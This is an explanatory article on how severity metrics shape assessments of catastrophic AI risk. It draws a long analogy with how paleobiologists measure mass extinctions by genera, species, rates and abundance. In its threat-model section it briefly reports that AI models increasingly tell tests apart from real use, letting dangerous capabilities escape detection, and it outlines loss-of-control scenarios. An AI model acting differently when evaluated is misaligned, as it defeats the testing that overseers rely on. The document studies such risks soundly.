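# Choosing Severity Metrics for Catastrophic AI Harms

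## What does a severity metric do in a risk assessment?

AI catastrophe scenarios can rank differently depending on whether an assessor counts deaths, financial losses, people affected or social functions lost. Rankings of mass extinctions also depend on the measure used. The end-Ordovician extinction, about 445 million years ago, ranks among the worst in the history of animal life by the share of genera (groups of closely related species) that died out, but among the mildest of the major crises by how much it changed ecosystems.

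A severity metric is a rule that turns the harm done by an event into a number or a rank. Different metrics can give different verdicts on the same event. *Late Ordovician Mass Extinction* (Harper, 2023) calls that event both a "massive taxonomic extinction" and a "relatively benign ecological extinction". *Quantifying ecological impacts of mass extinctions with network analysis of fossil communities* (Muscente, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reached the same split verdict by tracing which animals occurred together over time. The verdicts differ because they use different severity metrics, not because anyone misread the fossils. Anyone who calls an AI scenario "catastrophic" has also applied a severity metric, often without writing it down.

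### Risk and severity

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) follows international standards in defining risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Severity is the size of the harm if it happens.

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 50% chance of 200 deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, so an assessor who compares expected deaths treats them as equal. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators more often set several limits, each pairing a number of deaths with a likelihood, which keeps the risk of one huge disaster from being hidden in an average with many small ones.

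Both methods need a severity metric before they can start, and any harm the metric leaves out counts as zero. Suppose the outcome with 10,000 deaths is an epidemic that costs $1 billion, and the outcome with 200 deaths is a power-grid failure that costs $60 billion. With the probabilities unchanged, the expected losses in dollars are $10 million and $30 billion. The two risks are equal when measured in deaths but differ by a factor of 3,000 when measured in dollars.

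### Four choices behind one number

Calling an event "a catastrophe" depends on four choices that are easy to confuse: the quantity measured, the unit, the time window and the cut-off. A hypothetical flood on a river with two towns illustrates all four.

| | Upstream town | Downstream town |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Deaths in the first week | 12 | 2 |
| Deaths within six months | 12 | 17 |
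| Insured loss | 40 million dollars | 300 million dollars |
| Insured loss per resident | about 13,300 dollars | 5,000 dollars |
| Days without tap water | 2 | 21 |

The quantity is the kind of harm the assessor counts. The upstream town had the worse flood if the assessor counts deaths in the first week, but the downstream town did if the measure is insured loss or days without water. An assessor can also count events that usually lead to harm, such as a successful cyberattack or a terrorist group's acquisition of a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues note that the likelihood of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of the deaths that might follow, but that it is harder to decide what likelihood of the event to tolerate.

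The unit is what the quantity is measured in. For the same insurance claims, the downstream town ranks first in total dollars of insured loss, but the upstream town ranks first in dollars per resident. Percentages also need care because their meaning depends on the baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

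The time window is the period over which harm counts. Bad water killed 15 more people downstream in the months after the flood, so a six-month window reverses the first week's ranking. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues consider a 12-month window, which would suit a company's yearly planning, but note that a biological weapon might take several years to develop, so the harm could fall outside that window. The metric also needs limits on place and cause. A nuclear regulator can count harm within a set distance of the plant, but a company that sells an AI service worldwide may have to count harm anywhere.

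A severity threshold is the value of a metric above which an event counts as catastrophic or triggers a duty. If a relief fund pays out for floods that kill ten or more people in the first week, the upstream town gets money and the downstream town gets none. If the threshold is lowered to two, both qualify. Moving the threshold changes which events qualify but not how they rank. Only changing the metric, which consists of a quantity, a unit and a time window, can change the ranking. A dispute about whether the threshold should be ten deaths or a hundred therefore doesn't address the larger question of whether to count deaths at all.

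### The decisions that depend on severity

Risk assessors first use severity to decide which scenarios get attention. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to grade 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year window. They started from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's point that organisations have to triage because resources are finite and risks vary in severity. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and dividing effort in proportion, which requires a common metric for very different harms.

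Koessler and colleagues see an advantage in measuring cyber and biological risks in the same unit, because a company can then hold both to the same limit. Otherwise, it may unknowingly demand far more caution in one field than in the other. The researchers also acknowledge that while fatalities are relatively easy to measure, discrimination, disinformation and societal disruption still lack suitable metrics. They suggest that regulators might begin with the harms that are easy to measure, but warn them against neglecting the rest. The warning is needed because a budget allocated by measured severity leaves out harms that have no metric.

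A severity metric can also help decide which incidents must be reported. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as physical injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. This definition covers both a dented delivery robot and a regional blackout, so a reporting duty based on it would need a severity threshold to keep trivial cases from obscuring serious ones. Because the definition requires an event, it may also miss harms that build up over years. Of the 24 countries that the conference's writing group assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

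Then there is the release of a model. Koessler and colleagues describe a route from severity to release that runs through three steps:

1. A regulator or company sets a risk threshold, meaning a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that it will accept.
2. Analysts map the paths by which a model could cause that harm.
3. They work back along those paths to the capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. That capability becomes a "capability threshold", and a model that reaches it needs extra safeguards before training or release goes ahead.

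A severity metric can shape a release decision even when nobody calculates a risk at the time. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform such decisions without settling them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Past incidents supply little data, so the estimates have to rely on modelling and expert judgment. They also observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm. The companies paid little attention to how likely the harm was, and a decision that ignores likelihood depends almost entirely on severity.

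Another reason to choose the metric early is that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable after the fact. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance guards against this. The same argument applies to the metric, because a developer who can switch from dollars to deaths after seeing the test results keeps most of the freedom that the limit was meant to remove.

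### The main AI threat models

A threat model (Koessler and colleagues prefer "risk model") describes how a risk factor, such as an AI capability, leads to harm. Four kinds of threat model matter most for the choice of metric.

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, mainly with weapons or cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues include malware, the design of biological weapons and the use of autonomous weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes criminal groups and state-associated attackers already using general-purpose AI in their operations. More than 100 independent experts wrote the report, using evidence published before December 2025. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not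 rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons, and it is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still limits novices. Deaths and dollar losses suit this threat model fairly well as metrics, since an attack has a date and victims.

In loss-of-control scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go undetected before release. The possible harm ranges from a damaged computer network to an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential by extinction or otherwise, and few metrics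 can measure both.

Concentration of power means that a small group, whether a company, a government or a faction within one, uses AI to gain control that others can no longer contest. Saeri and colleagues list "power centralization" among their 24 risks, but it has no heading of its own in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and is not one of the five broad areas of risk in the World Internet Conference's list. It is difficult to assess partly because a bloodless takeover scores zero on a count of deaths and might even raise output for a while.

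Slow social harm accumulates through ordinary use, without an attack or accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes effects on jobs and human autonomy in this category. The early evidence it cites showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, and some weakening of critical thinking among people who rely on AI tools. The World Internet Conference's writing group also sees long-term effects building up in employment and education, and recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment because there is more time to intervene. Rules about causation can exclude this whole class of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a threshold limited to first-order effects, which would count harm to an AI system's users but not to the workers the system displaces.

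### The fossil basics

Paleobiologists, who study the history of life through fossils, have had to make the same four choices. The quantity they measure is often the loss of taxa, which are named groups of organisms. Related species form a genus, and related genera form a family. The rank at which they count losses serves as the unit. Harper puts the losses of the end-Ordovician extinction at some 25% of families, 40% of genera and 80% of species. The percentages are lower at higher ranks because a family survives if even one of its species does.

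Biologists usually count species, but most paleontologists don't trust species-level names for fossils, which preserve too little of an animal's form. Marshall (2023) explains in *Forty years later* that the genus is therefore the standard unit for marine animals. Researchers estimate species losses from data on higher ranks, and Marshall warns that no method for doing this is fully secure. One recalculation he cites would put every major extinction except the end-Permian below 75% of species, so Harper's 80% is best read as a high estimate.

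The usual time window is the geological stage, a named interval in the official timescale. Stages averaged 7.4 million years in the study that made the major extinctions famous, and they range from under 1 million to almost 20 million. Measuring over a window that wide can make a crisis look much slower than it was. The last stage of the Triassic may have lasted 7 million years, but the oxygen crisis in the sea at the end of that stage took about 50,000. Marshall estimates that the true extinction rate was roughly 100 times the rate calculated from stage-level data.

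In that famous study, from 1982, David Raup and Jack Sepkoski examined losses of marine families across 76 stages and picked out the five extinctions now known as the Big Five. The International Commission on Stratigraphy, which maintains the official timescale, gives these ages for the boundaries that mark them:

| Extinction | Boundary | Age (million years) |
|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | Ordovician to Silurian | 443.1 |
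| Late Devonian | Frasnian to Famennian stage; Devonian to Carboniferous | 372.15; 358.86 |
| End-Permian | Permian to Triassic | 251.902 |
| End-Triassic | Triassic to Jurassic | 201.4 |
| End-Cretaceous | Cretaceous to Paleogene | 66.0 |

The Late Devonian has two dates because it was a cluster of extinctions spread over some 13 million years. The end-Ordovician losses began slightly before the boundary, so Harper dates them to about 445 to 443 million years ago.

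Nothing in the data requires counting exactly five mass extinctions. In 1986, Sepkoski defined a mass extinction as a substantial rise in extinction in more than one widespread group, over a geologically short time, with at least a temporary fall in diversity, but he gave no figure for any of these. Raup and Sepkoski thought that their five were statistically distinct from background extinction, but within a year a critic showed that the gap disappears under a better-fitting assumption about how extinction rates vary. Marshall reviewed the later work and found a continuum from the smallest events to the largest, and he calls the choice of five "somewhat arbitrary".

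## How do paleobiologists count what an extinction destroyed?

Raup and Sepkoski (1982) identified the Big Five in *Mass Extinctions in the Marine Fossil Record* by dividing the number of marine families that died out in each geological stage by the length of the stage. They did not adjust for how many families were alive at the time. When later researchers made that adjustment and counted genera instead of families, most of the highest rates fell in the Cambrian and early Ordovician, the oldest part of the record of abundant animal life. Marshall notes that the Big Five are not the five biggest extinctions on that measure.

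### Four measures, four rankings

Paleobiologists measure extinctions using the number of taxa that died out during an interval (E), the number alive when it began (D, the "standing diversity"), and the length of the interval (t). In *Are We in a Sixth Mass Extinction?*, Bocchi, Bokulich and colleagues compare four measures that researchers have built from these numbers: E, E/D, E/t and E/D/t. The table applies all four to three invented extinctions.

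| | Early event | Middle event | Late event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genera alive at the start (D) | 200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Genera that died out (E) | 100 | 400 | 240 |
| Length of interval in million years (t) | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Share lost (E/D) | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Genera lost per million years (E/t) | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| Share lost per million years (E/D/t) | 10% | 4% | 15% |

Each measure ranks the events in a different order. The Middle event is the worst by raw count and the mildest by share lost per million years. The Early event ranks first by share lost and last by both E and E/t.

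The raw count, E, makes the Early event look small because little was alive to lose. Paleobiologists face this problem in practice because marine diversity seems to have grown a good deal over the past 500 million years, so raw counts make recent events look larger. Dividing by D corrects for this, just as loss per resident did for the flooded towns. But D is itself estimated from an incomplete record, so dividing by it adds a new error.

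E/D also doesn't distinguish a sudden collapse from a loss spread over ten million years. E/t does, but it doesn't correct for diversity, and it spreads the extinctions evenly over an interval when they may all have happened at the end. E/D/t has the best theoretical case, and Marshall describes it as the standard form of an extinction rate. But it requires all three quantities, each hard to estimate from fossils, so it carries the most uncertainty, according to Bocchi and colleagues. They found no consensus on which of the four metrics should define a mass extinction.

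*Adjusting global extinction rates to account for taxonomic susceptibility* (Wang and Bush, 2008) demonstrates a less obvious fault in share lost, using real data on the three main classes of molluscs.

| | Genera alive, end-Ordovician | Share lost | Genera alive, end-Permian | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cephalopods (squid and their relatives) | 103.9 | 75% | 48.3 | 77% |
| Bivalves (clams and their relatives) | 80.1 | 60.0% | 80.3 | 60.1% |
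| Gastropods (snails and their relatives) | 73.6 | 43% | 101.2 | 52% |
| All three | 257.6 | 61% | 229.8 | 60% |

(The fractions come from genera that the compilers could not place in a single interval.) The end-Permian extinction was worse for every class of mollusc, but the end-Ordovician was worse for molluscs as a whole, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. It happened because cephalopods die out easily and made up a much larger share of molluscs in the Ordovician. After adjusting for the mix of classes, Wang and Bush estimated that a genus in an average class had a 60% chance of dying out in the end-Ordovician extinction and a 64% chance in the end-Permian.

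Whether to make that adjustment depends on what the number is for. Wang and Bush compare using the share lost to measuring an earthquake by the damage it does, which depends on the buildings as well as the shaking. The unadjusted figure is suited to measuring what life lost, and the adjusted one to measuring how violent the cause was. The reversal in the mollusc data amounts to only a percentage point, and Wang and Bush expect strict reversals to be rarer when the total includes many classes.

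### From genera to species

Paleobiologists count genera instead of species partly because fossils are often poorly preserved and partly because the people who name them disagree. A "splitter" may see three species in a drawer of shells where a "lumper" sees one. Bocchi and colleagues point out that counting genera avoids much of this disagreement, because the disputed species usually belong to one genus either way. According to a review cited in Raup's *The Role of Extinction in Evolution* (1995), specialists accept 336 named dinosaur species, half of which are known from a single specimen. A tally of when such species last appear would mostly reflect which fossils collectors happened to find.

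Genus lists contain plenty of mistakes too, but these seem to distort diversity curves less than one would expect. Marshall describes a recheck of 941 trilobite genera in Sepkoski's compendium, the database behind most of this work. It found errors in 70% of the entries, yet the corrected curve of diversity through time was almost indistinguishable from the old one, presumably because some errors raised the count and others lowered it. Nobody has done a comparable check across all the other groups.

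Genus counts understate species losses, so researchers convert one into the other. One method takes the ratio of species to genera in well-studied groups and applies it to other groups. Another is rarefaction, which predicts how many genera or families a random sample of species will contain. Researchers use it to estimate how many species survived by finding how many, drawn at random from those alive before the extinction, would include as many genera or families as appear in the fossil record afterwards.

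Suppose every genus has three species, and each species has an independent 80% chance of dying out. A genus disappears only if all three species do, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A paleobiologist who observes that 51% of genera vanished can work backwards to infer that 80% of species did.

Species deaths are often not independent, because close relatives tend to share habitats and weaknesses and so die together. In the extreme case, where every genus either survives whole or vanishes whole, losing 51% of genera means losing 51% of species. The same fossils are therefore compatible with any species loss from 51% to 80%, and a method that assumes independent deaths will give 80%.

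Raup (1979), in *Size of the Permo-Triassic Bottleneck and Its Evolutionary Implications*, applied rarefaction to data on families and orders and calculated that "as many as 96 percent" of marine species may have died out in the Late Permian. This number, the best known in the field, was an upper limit, but many later writers repeated it as an estimate.

Stanley (2016), in *Estimates of the magnitudes of major marine mass extinctions in earth history*, lowered the figure to about 81%. He argued that the older calculation had merged two separate crises, one in the Middle Permian and one at the end of the period. He also corrected rarefaction for the tendency of related species to die out together, and he subtracted the extinctions that would have happened without a crisis.

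In *Downgrading the Great Dying* (Morton, 2017), David Bottjer, a paleontologist outside the study, called the difference between losing 96% and 81% of species "not enormous" but significant. The difference is more striking when counted in survivors, since 19% of species survived under the lower estimate, nearly five times the 4% under the higher one. The lower estimate also changes the explanation for the losses. Raup had reasoned that with so few survivors, chance alone could have wiped out whole groups. Stanley counts about 90 orders and more than 220 families that survived, and concludes that life did not nearly disappear.

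### The 75% line

Many accounts define a mass extinction as the loss of more than 75% of species in a geologically short time. Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues use this definition in *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?*, where "short" typically means under two million years. Their figures for the Big Five appear below, beside the genus losses that Bocchi and colleagues take from Stanley.

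| Extinction | Genera lost (Barnosky and colleagues) | Species lost (Barnosky and colleagues) | Genera lost (Stanley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | 57% | 86% | 42.5% |
| Late Devonian | 35% | 75% | 19% (end-Devonian crisis only) |
| End-Permian | 56% | 96% | 62% |
| End-Triassic | 47% | 80% | not listed |
| End-Cretaceous | 40% | 76% | 39% |

The smallest species loss on the list is 75%, the same as the threshold. Marshall explains that paleontologists had already picked these five intervals because extinction in them stood out from the intervals on either side. The 75% figure describes the five after the fact and was not used to select them.

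Only the end-Permian event, at 81%, meets the definition's threshold in Stanley's recalculation. *History is written by the victors*, a study of how survivors shape the fossil record, quotes his end-Cretaceous figure as about 68%. Applied strictly, the definition would exclude the extinction that ended the dinosaurs, which suggests that something is wrong with it.

The table also shows how much depends on the conversion from genera to species. The end-Ordovician event has a slightly higher genus loss than the end-Permian, 57% to 56%, but its species loss is ten points lower. Stanley's genus loss for the end-Permian is higher than the one in Barnosky and colleagues' table, although his species loss is much lower. In the simple model with equal-sized genera and independent deaths, losing 56% of genera and 96% of species would require about 14 species in every genus, while Stanley's figures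 require only about two. Real genera vary in size and related species do die out together, so neither number is an estimate of actual genus size, but the contrast suggests that the 56% and 96% figures fit together poorly. The 96% came from data on families and orders, and the 56% came from a later count of genera.

### Deaths that belong to another cause or another time

Raup estimated that the Big Five mass extinctions together account for about 4% of all species extinctions in the past 600 million years. Most of the rest are background extinctions, the steady loss of taxa in ordinary times. A longer interval includes more background extinction, so part of an event's apparent severity may only reflect the length of the interval used to measure it.

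Suppose that, in the invented events, ordinary causes remove 2% of the starting genera every million years and no new genera appear. These background losses account for 20 of the Early event's 100 losses, 200 of the Middle event's 400 and 32 of the Late event's 240. That leaves crisis losses of 80, 200 and 208, or 44%, 25% and 27% of the genera still alive when each crisis struck. The Late event now exceeds the Middle event in both the number and the share of genera lost.

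Paleobiologists can also express an extinction's severity as the time background extinction would take to cause the same losses. Raup (1978), in *Cohort analysis of generic survivorship*, calculated that the extra extinctions near the end of the Permian equalled about 85 million years of background extinction. This figure is easier to grasp than a percentage, but any error in the background rate carries over into it.

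Diversity can fall without more extinctions. Marshall compares this to Japan, where people are living longer but the population is shrinking because births have fallen. Suppose a sea has 100 genera and normally loses 20 and gains 20 in an interval. If it gains only 5, it ends with 85, even though extinction has not changed. Richard Bambach and two colleagues argued in 2004 that this drop in new genera, called reduced origination, caused two-thirds of the diversity loss in the Late Devonian and end-Triassic events. They proposed the term "mass depletion" for such losses, and in 2006 Bambach concluded that only the other three of the Big Five were unambiguous mass extinctions.

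This demotion has not held up well. Marshall reviewed two analyses, from 2003 and 2019, that corrected for gaps in the fossil record. In both, origination rose towards the end of the Devonian and the Triassic, so the apparent shortage of new genera was probably an artefact. Even so, a count of the genera that remain cannot separate extinctions from a shortage of new genera, and a count of extinctions alone omits origination, which also affects diversity.

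Gaps in the fossil record also make extinctions appear earlier than they were, because the last known fossil of a genus is almost always older than its last living member. If a thousand genera die out on one day, their last known fossils will be scattered through the rocks below that day's layer, with those of common animals generally closer to it than those of rare ones. A sudden extinction therefore looks gradual. Paleobiologists call this the Signor–Lipps effect, and Marshall reports that it can shift apparent extinctions back by one or two stages. It lowers the true extinction peak and raises the counts in the stages before it, though it is unlikely to create a peak where there was none. The effect makes the Middle Permian crisis hard to assess, because some of the extinctions that researchers assign to it may be end-Permian extinctions with early last fossils.

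Gaps in the rock record can also cause the opposite error, making a slow decline look like a sudden pulse. Where sediment stopped forming for a long time, the last fossils of many genera cluster just below the break. Marshall cites work that found such clusters at all the big extinctions except the end-Cretaceous. The extinctions with these clusters may have lasted tens or hundreds of thousands of years longer than they appear to in the rocks.

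### How the length of the interval changes the rate

Every measure that divides by t depends on these dates, and the end-Triassic event is the clearest example. Barnosky and colleagues put the loss at 47% of genera. Spread over the seven million years that the stage may have lasted, that is about 7% per million years, but over the 50,000 years of the oxygen crisis it is 940% per million years. A rate of 940% means that every genus would have been gone in a little over 100,000 years if the losses had continued at that pace. The second rate is 140 times the first, which is the source of Marshall's rough hundredfold.

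Estimates of duration have changed as much for other events. Researchers once thought the end-Permian marine crisis spanned the last ten million years of the Permian, but *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies* cites recent work that puts it at about 61,000 years. For the end-Cretaceous event, Barnosky and colleagues give a range from 2.5 million years to less than one year. Because the share lost is the same at both ends of that range, the rate differs by a factor of more than two million.

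The ranking in the invented table can change in the same way. If better dating showed that the Middle event's 400 losses all fell in the last half-million years of its interval, its share lost per million years would rise from 4% to 80%, moving it from last place to first.

Measuring extinction over shorter windows raises the maximum rate, even when no dates are revised. For mammals over the past thousand years, Barnosky and colleagues found a maximum of about 24 extinctions per million species-years (E/D/t, with species as the unit) in windows of 1,000 years, and about 693 in windows of one year. In windows under a thousand years, the most common rate was zero. A short window contains either a burst of extinctions or none, which is one reason the dispute over a sixth mass extinction is hard to settle with rates alone.

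A time window much longer than an extinction dilutes its losses, but a much shorter one can hide a slow extinction. In one analysis that Marshall discusses, which used million-year steps, the Late Devonian crisis barely registered because its losses were spread over so many steps that no single one looked unusual.

### Two mass extinctions or eighteen

Researchers have so many choices to make that they arrive at different numbers of mass extinctions. Bocchi and colleagues collected different totals, including those of John Phillips, who drew the first curve of diversity through time; Norman Newell, who revived the subject in the 1950s and 1960s; Raup and Sepkoski; Bambach; and Grzegorz Racki.

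| Count by | Year | Mass extinctions | What qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips | 1860 | 2 | The low points that he used to divide the eras of life |
| Newell | 1963 | 8 | Major crises, with the present one included |
| Raup and Sepkoski | 1982 | 4 or 5 | Four that stood out statistically, plus the Late Devonian |
| Bambach | 2006 | 3 or 18 | Clear extinction-driven losses, or every peak that fits Sepkoski's definition of 1986 |
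| Racki | 2021 | 2 | Events with both heavy losses of taxa and severe ecological damage |

Bambach's two totals are the most informative because one person got both from the same data. The total of 18 also changed when Melott and Bambach (2013) applied the same method to a revised timescale. They identified 19 intervals of marked extinction in the past 470 million years and six more before that.

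The number of extinction events counted depends on the severity threshold, because extinctions come in all sizes. Raup's *A kill curve for Phanerozoic marine species* uses the time ranges of 17,621 genera to estimate how often losses of a given size occur. Short episodes that kill at least 10% of species occur about once every million years on average, those that kill at least 30% every 10 million years, and those that kill at least 65% every 100 million years. Over 600 million years, a 10% threshold would therefore give about 600 events, a 30% threshold about 60, and a 65% threshold about six. The curve provides no basis for choosing among these thresholds.

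Raup compared the choice to practices in seismology and meteorology. Seismologists give each earthquake a magnitude on a continuous scale and don't need to decide where small ones stop and big ones begin. Meteorologists call a tropical storm a hurricane once its sustained winds reach 64 knots, although a storm at 63 knots is nearly the same. Raup thought paleontologists should work like seismologists, because splitting extinctions into "mass" and "background" hides structure in the data. Still, the hurricane line is a useful severity threshold, for instance in deciding when to evacuate a coast. It causes problems only when people mistake it for a natural boundary between kinds of storm.

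Jablonski (2005), in *Mass extinctions and macroevolution*, challenged the idea that extinction sizes form a continuum. Extinction rates were high throughout the Cambrian and early Ordovician and have declined since, so ordinary intervals from that time may fill a gap that would otherwise separate later background extinction from mass extinctions. When researchers leave out those early intervals or adjust for the decline, at least three events (the end-Ordovician, end-Permian and end-Cretaceous) form a separate cluster. Marshall replies that the gap doesn't appear in any analysis that corrects for the incompleteness of the fossil record, and that seems the better evidence on size. Jablonski also argues that the traits protecting a group in ordinary times often stop protecting it in a mass extinction, so the largest events could differ in kind even if their magnitudes form a smooth series.

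The Big Five label is still defensible if it means only "the biggest five since the early Ordovician". Marshall compared two very different attempts to correct for missing fossils. One started from Sepkoski's compendium and searched for the true rates that would best reproduce its pattern of first and last appearances. The other used about 29,500 genera from the Paleobiology Database, an online record of individual fossil finds, and adjusted for uneven sampling. Both corrections sharpened the extinction peaks and ranked the same five highest. Both databases draw on the published literature, and Marshall allows that they could share an uncorrected bias. Even so, the list has stayed the same across changes in database, taxonomic rank and statistical method.

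The cut-off after the fifth event is weaker. Marshall counts another six or so intervals that could qualify, and thinks one could defend any number from a "Big One" (the end-Permian) to about a "Big Dozen". The ranking of the five also varies between analyses. The end-Triassic was the least intense of them in the 1982 family counts, but comes second to the end-Permian in both corrected analyses of genera.

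## Why measure abundance instead of extinctions?

A count of extinctions changes only when the last member of a species dies. If a fish species falls from a billion individuals to a thousand, the count stays the same, but it rises when the last ten snails of a species die on one island. Hull, Darroch and Erwin (2015), in *Rarity in mass extinctions and the future of ecosystems*, argued that a decline like the fish's may change the living world more than an extinction like the snail's. They proposed judging the present crisis by mass rarity, in which many formerly common species have become scarce without dying out.

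### How rarity can pass for extinction

The argument for measuring abundance starts from the claim that common species perform most of an ecosystem's functions. Elkhorn coral was one of the most abundant species in the Caribbean 3,000 years ago. It still exists, but it is now too rare to provide a home for fish, according to Yale Scientific's *Is Time Running Out?*, which is based on interviews with all three researchers. Hull and her co-authors call such species ecological "ghosts". Ecologists also use the term "functionally extinct". *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* (Hatfield, Allen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a population so small that it has little effect on other species and no realistic prospect of recovery.

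If common species carry out most of an ecosystem's functions, the ecosystem can change long before any of them dies out. According to Shelton (2015), who reported on the research for Yale, the team's review of the fossil record found that the only factor tied with certainty to ecological change across extinction boundaries was the rarity of organisms that had been abundant. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because every common species that dies out becomes rare first, so rarity would accompany the change even if extinction caused most of the damage.

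Plotnick and Wagner (2018) found that the 100 most frequently found genera made up about half of all fossil occurrences in the three groups they examined, while most genera turned up at only one or a few sites. A species that becomes rare can therefore disappear from the fossil record while it is still alive.

The number of species that appear to have gone extinct depends on how thoroughly people have searched. Suppose 100 species of shellfish live on a seabed in equal numbers, and a paleontologist collects 500 of their fossil shells. Each species makes up 1% of the shells, so the chance of missing any given one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and the collection will contain about 99 of the species. Later a new species takes over the seabed, and the original 100 together make up only 1% of the shells, or 0.01% each. Another 500 shells will contain only about five of the original species, so the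 paleontologist would infer that 95% of them had died out, although none had. A collection of 50,000 shells would again contain about 99 of them.

Species that recover may reappear in younger rocks, and paleontologists call these Lazarus taxa. Their return shows that they had not gone extinct when they disappeared from the fossil record, but a species that stays rare for thousands of years and then dies out leaves no such clue. Hatfield and colleagues accept that if enough common species become rare today, future paleobiologists working only from fossils would see a mass extinction.

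Hull and her co-authors set out three ways in which a crisis could unfold:

1. **Instantaneous collapse.** A trigger, such as an asteroid impact, kills most species within a few hundred years.
2. **Delayed extinction.** The trigger kills some species, and the damaged ecosystem can't sustain itself, so further extinctions follow.
3. **Elevated extinction risk.** The trigger kills no species outright but makes common, important ones rare, which raises the risk that the whole ecosystem will collapse.

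Researchers can't yet use marine fossils to tell these scenarios apart. Darroch told Shelton that ecosystems can collapse in 100 to 10,000 years, but a couple of centimetres of rock may represent tens or hundreds of thousands of years. He had begun testing the problem with a model that spreads species across a map and makes the common ones rare, to see what the fossils would preserve. The third scenario is a plausible account of past crises, but nobody has confirmed it.

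Rarity has a practical advantage for judging an event still under way, because an ecologist can compare a species' abundance today with its past abundance without waiting for it to die out. The final share of species lost is unknown until the event ends, and an extinction rate depends heavily on the length of the period over which it is measured.

### The end-Guadalupian crisis

In at least one crisis in the fossil record, abundance changed far more than the number of extinctions would suggest. This was the end-Guadalupian extinction, about 260 million years ago, a Middle Permian crisis that Stanley distinguished from the larger one at the end of the period. Early estimates put its losses at 60% of genera, which would have made it second only to the end-Permian extinction. Clapham compiled a new global database in *Small taxonomic and large ecological effects of the end-Guadalupian extinction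 (Late Permian)* and lowered the figure to 38%.

Clapham also recorded which animals were most common in fossil assemblages, the groups of fossils found together. Bivalves and gastropods, such as clams and snails, rose from an average of 1.5% of individuals before the crisis to nearly 50% afterwards. These animals are typical of modern seas, so Clapham concluded that much more of the shift towards modern marine life happened at this point than researchers had thought. Measuring abundance made the crisis look more important, even though the genus count had made it look milder than before.

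The abundance count is also less affected by the Signor–Lipps effect, which makes it hard to tell this crisis's genus losses from those of the end-Permian. Missing fossils of rare genera can't explain why clams and snails became so common in the rocks between the two events.

However, a group's share can rise because the group grows or because others decline. Imagine a patch of seabed with 1,000 animals, 15 of which are clams or snails. The clams and snails would make up half of the total if the other 985 animals fell to 15, a collapse of 98%. They would also make up half if they multiplied to 985 and nothing else declined. Clapham's percentages show that different animals came to dominate the sea floor, but not how many animals the sea lost.

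### Is a sixth mass extinction under way?

Researchers who ask whether humans are causing a sixth mass extinction have to measure an event that hasn't finished. Most of them set the threshold at 75% of species lost, and nobody in the main dispute thinks the world has reached it. They disagree about how much has already been lost, whether losses are speeding up and how far they will go.

In 2011, Barnosky and colleagues made an influential case for concern by extrapolating from threatened species. As Hatfield and colleagues recount, if every threatened species died out within a century and losses continued at that rate, land-dwelling amphibians, birds and mammals would lose 75% of their species in about 240 to 540 years. In 2023, the ecologists Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argued that genera of tetrapods (amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals) were disappearing at a rapidly accelerating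 rate, and warned that the losses could bring down civilisation.

*The Sixth Mass Extinction* (Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine, 2022) argued that official records miss most extinctions. The standard source is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which grades species by their risk of extinction. IUCN had assessed all known bird species and 91% of mammals, but under 1% of insects. It is also slow to declare a species extinct, because a mistaken declaration could end protection for a surviving species. It still listed the Eskimo curlew, a wading bird last reliably seen in 1963, as critically endangered. On the Pacific island of Rurutu, searches for 19 local species from one family of land snails found only empty shells.

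To estimate the extinctions missing from the Red List, Cowie and colleagues used a random sample of 200 land snail species from around the world, which experts had assessed individually. The sample suggested that 10–17% of land snail species had died out. They assumed that the snails were representative of life outside the sea, that three-quarters of all species live there, and that marine extinctions were negligible. These assumptions imply that about 7.5–13% of known species have died out since about 1500, or 150,000 to 260,000 of roughly two million, compared with 882 on the Red List. The researchers call their first assumption "bold". They conclude that a sixth mass extinction has probably started but is far from complete.

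The main counterargument comes from *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025). They found that 102 genera had died out since 1500, or 0.45% of the 22,760 genera in which the IUCN had assessed at least one species. Of the 102, 58 were birds or mammals. About three-quarters lived only on islands, which hold about a fifth of species, and 79 clearly contained only one species. Invasive species caused most of the island extinctions, whereas habitat loss is now the greatest threat to endangered species. Wiens and Saban therefore doubt that past losses are a good guide to future ones.

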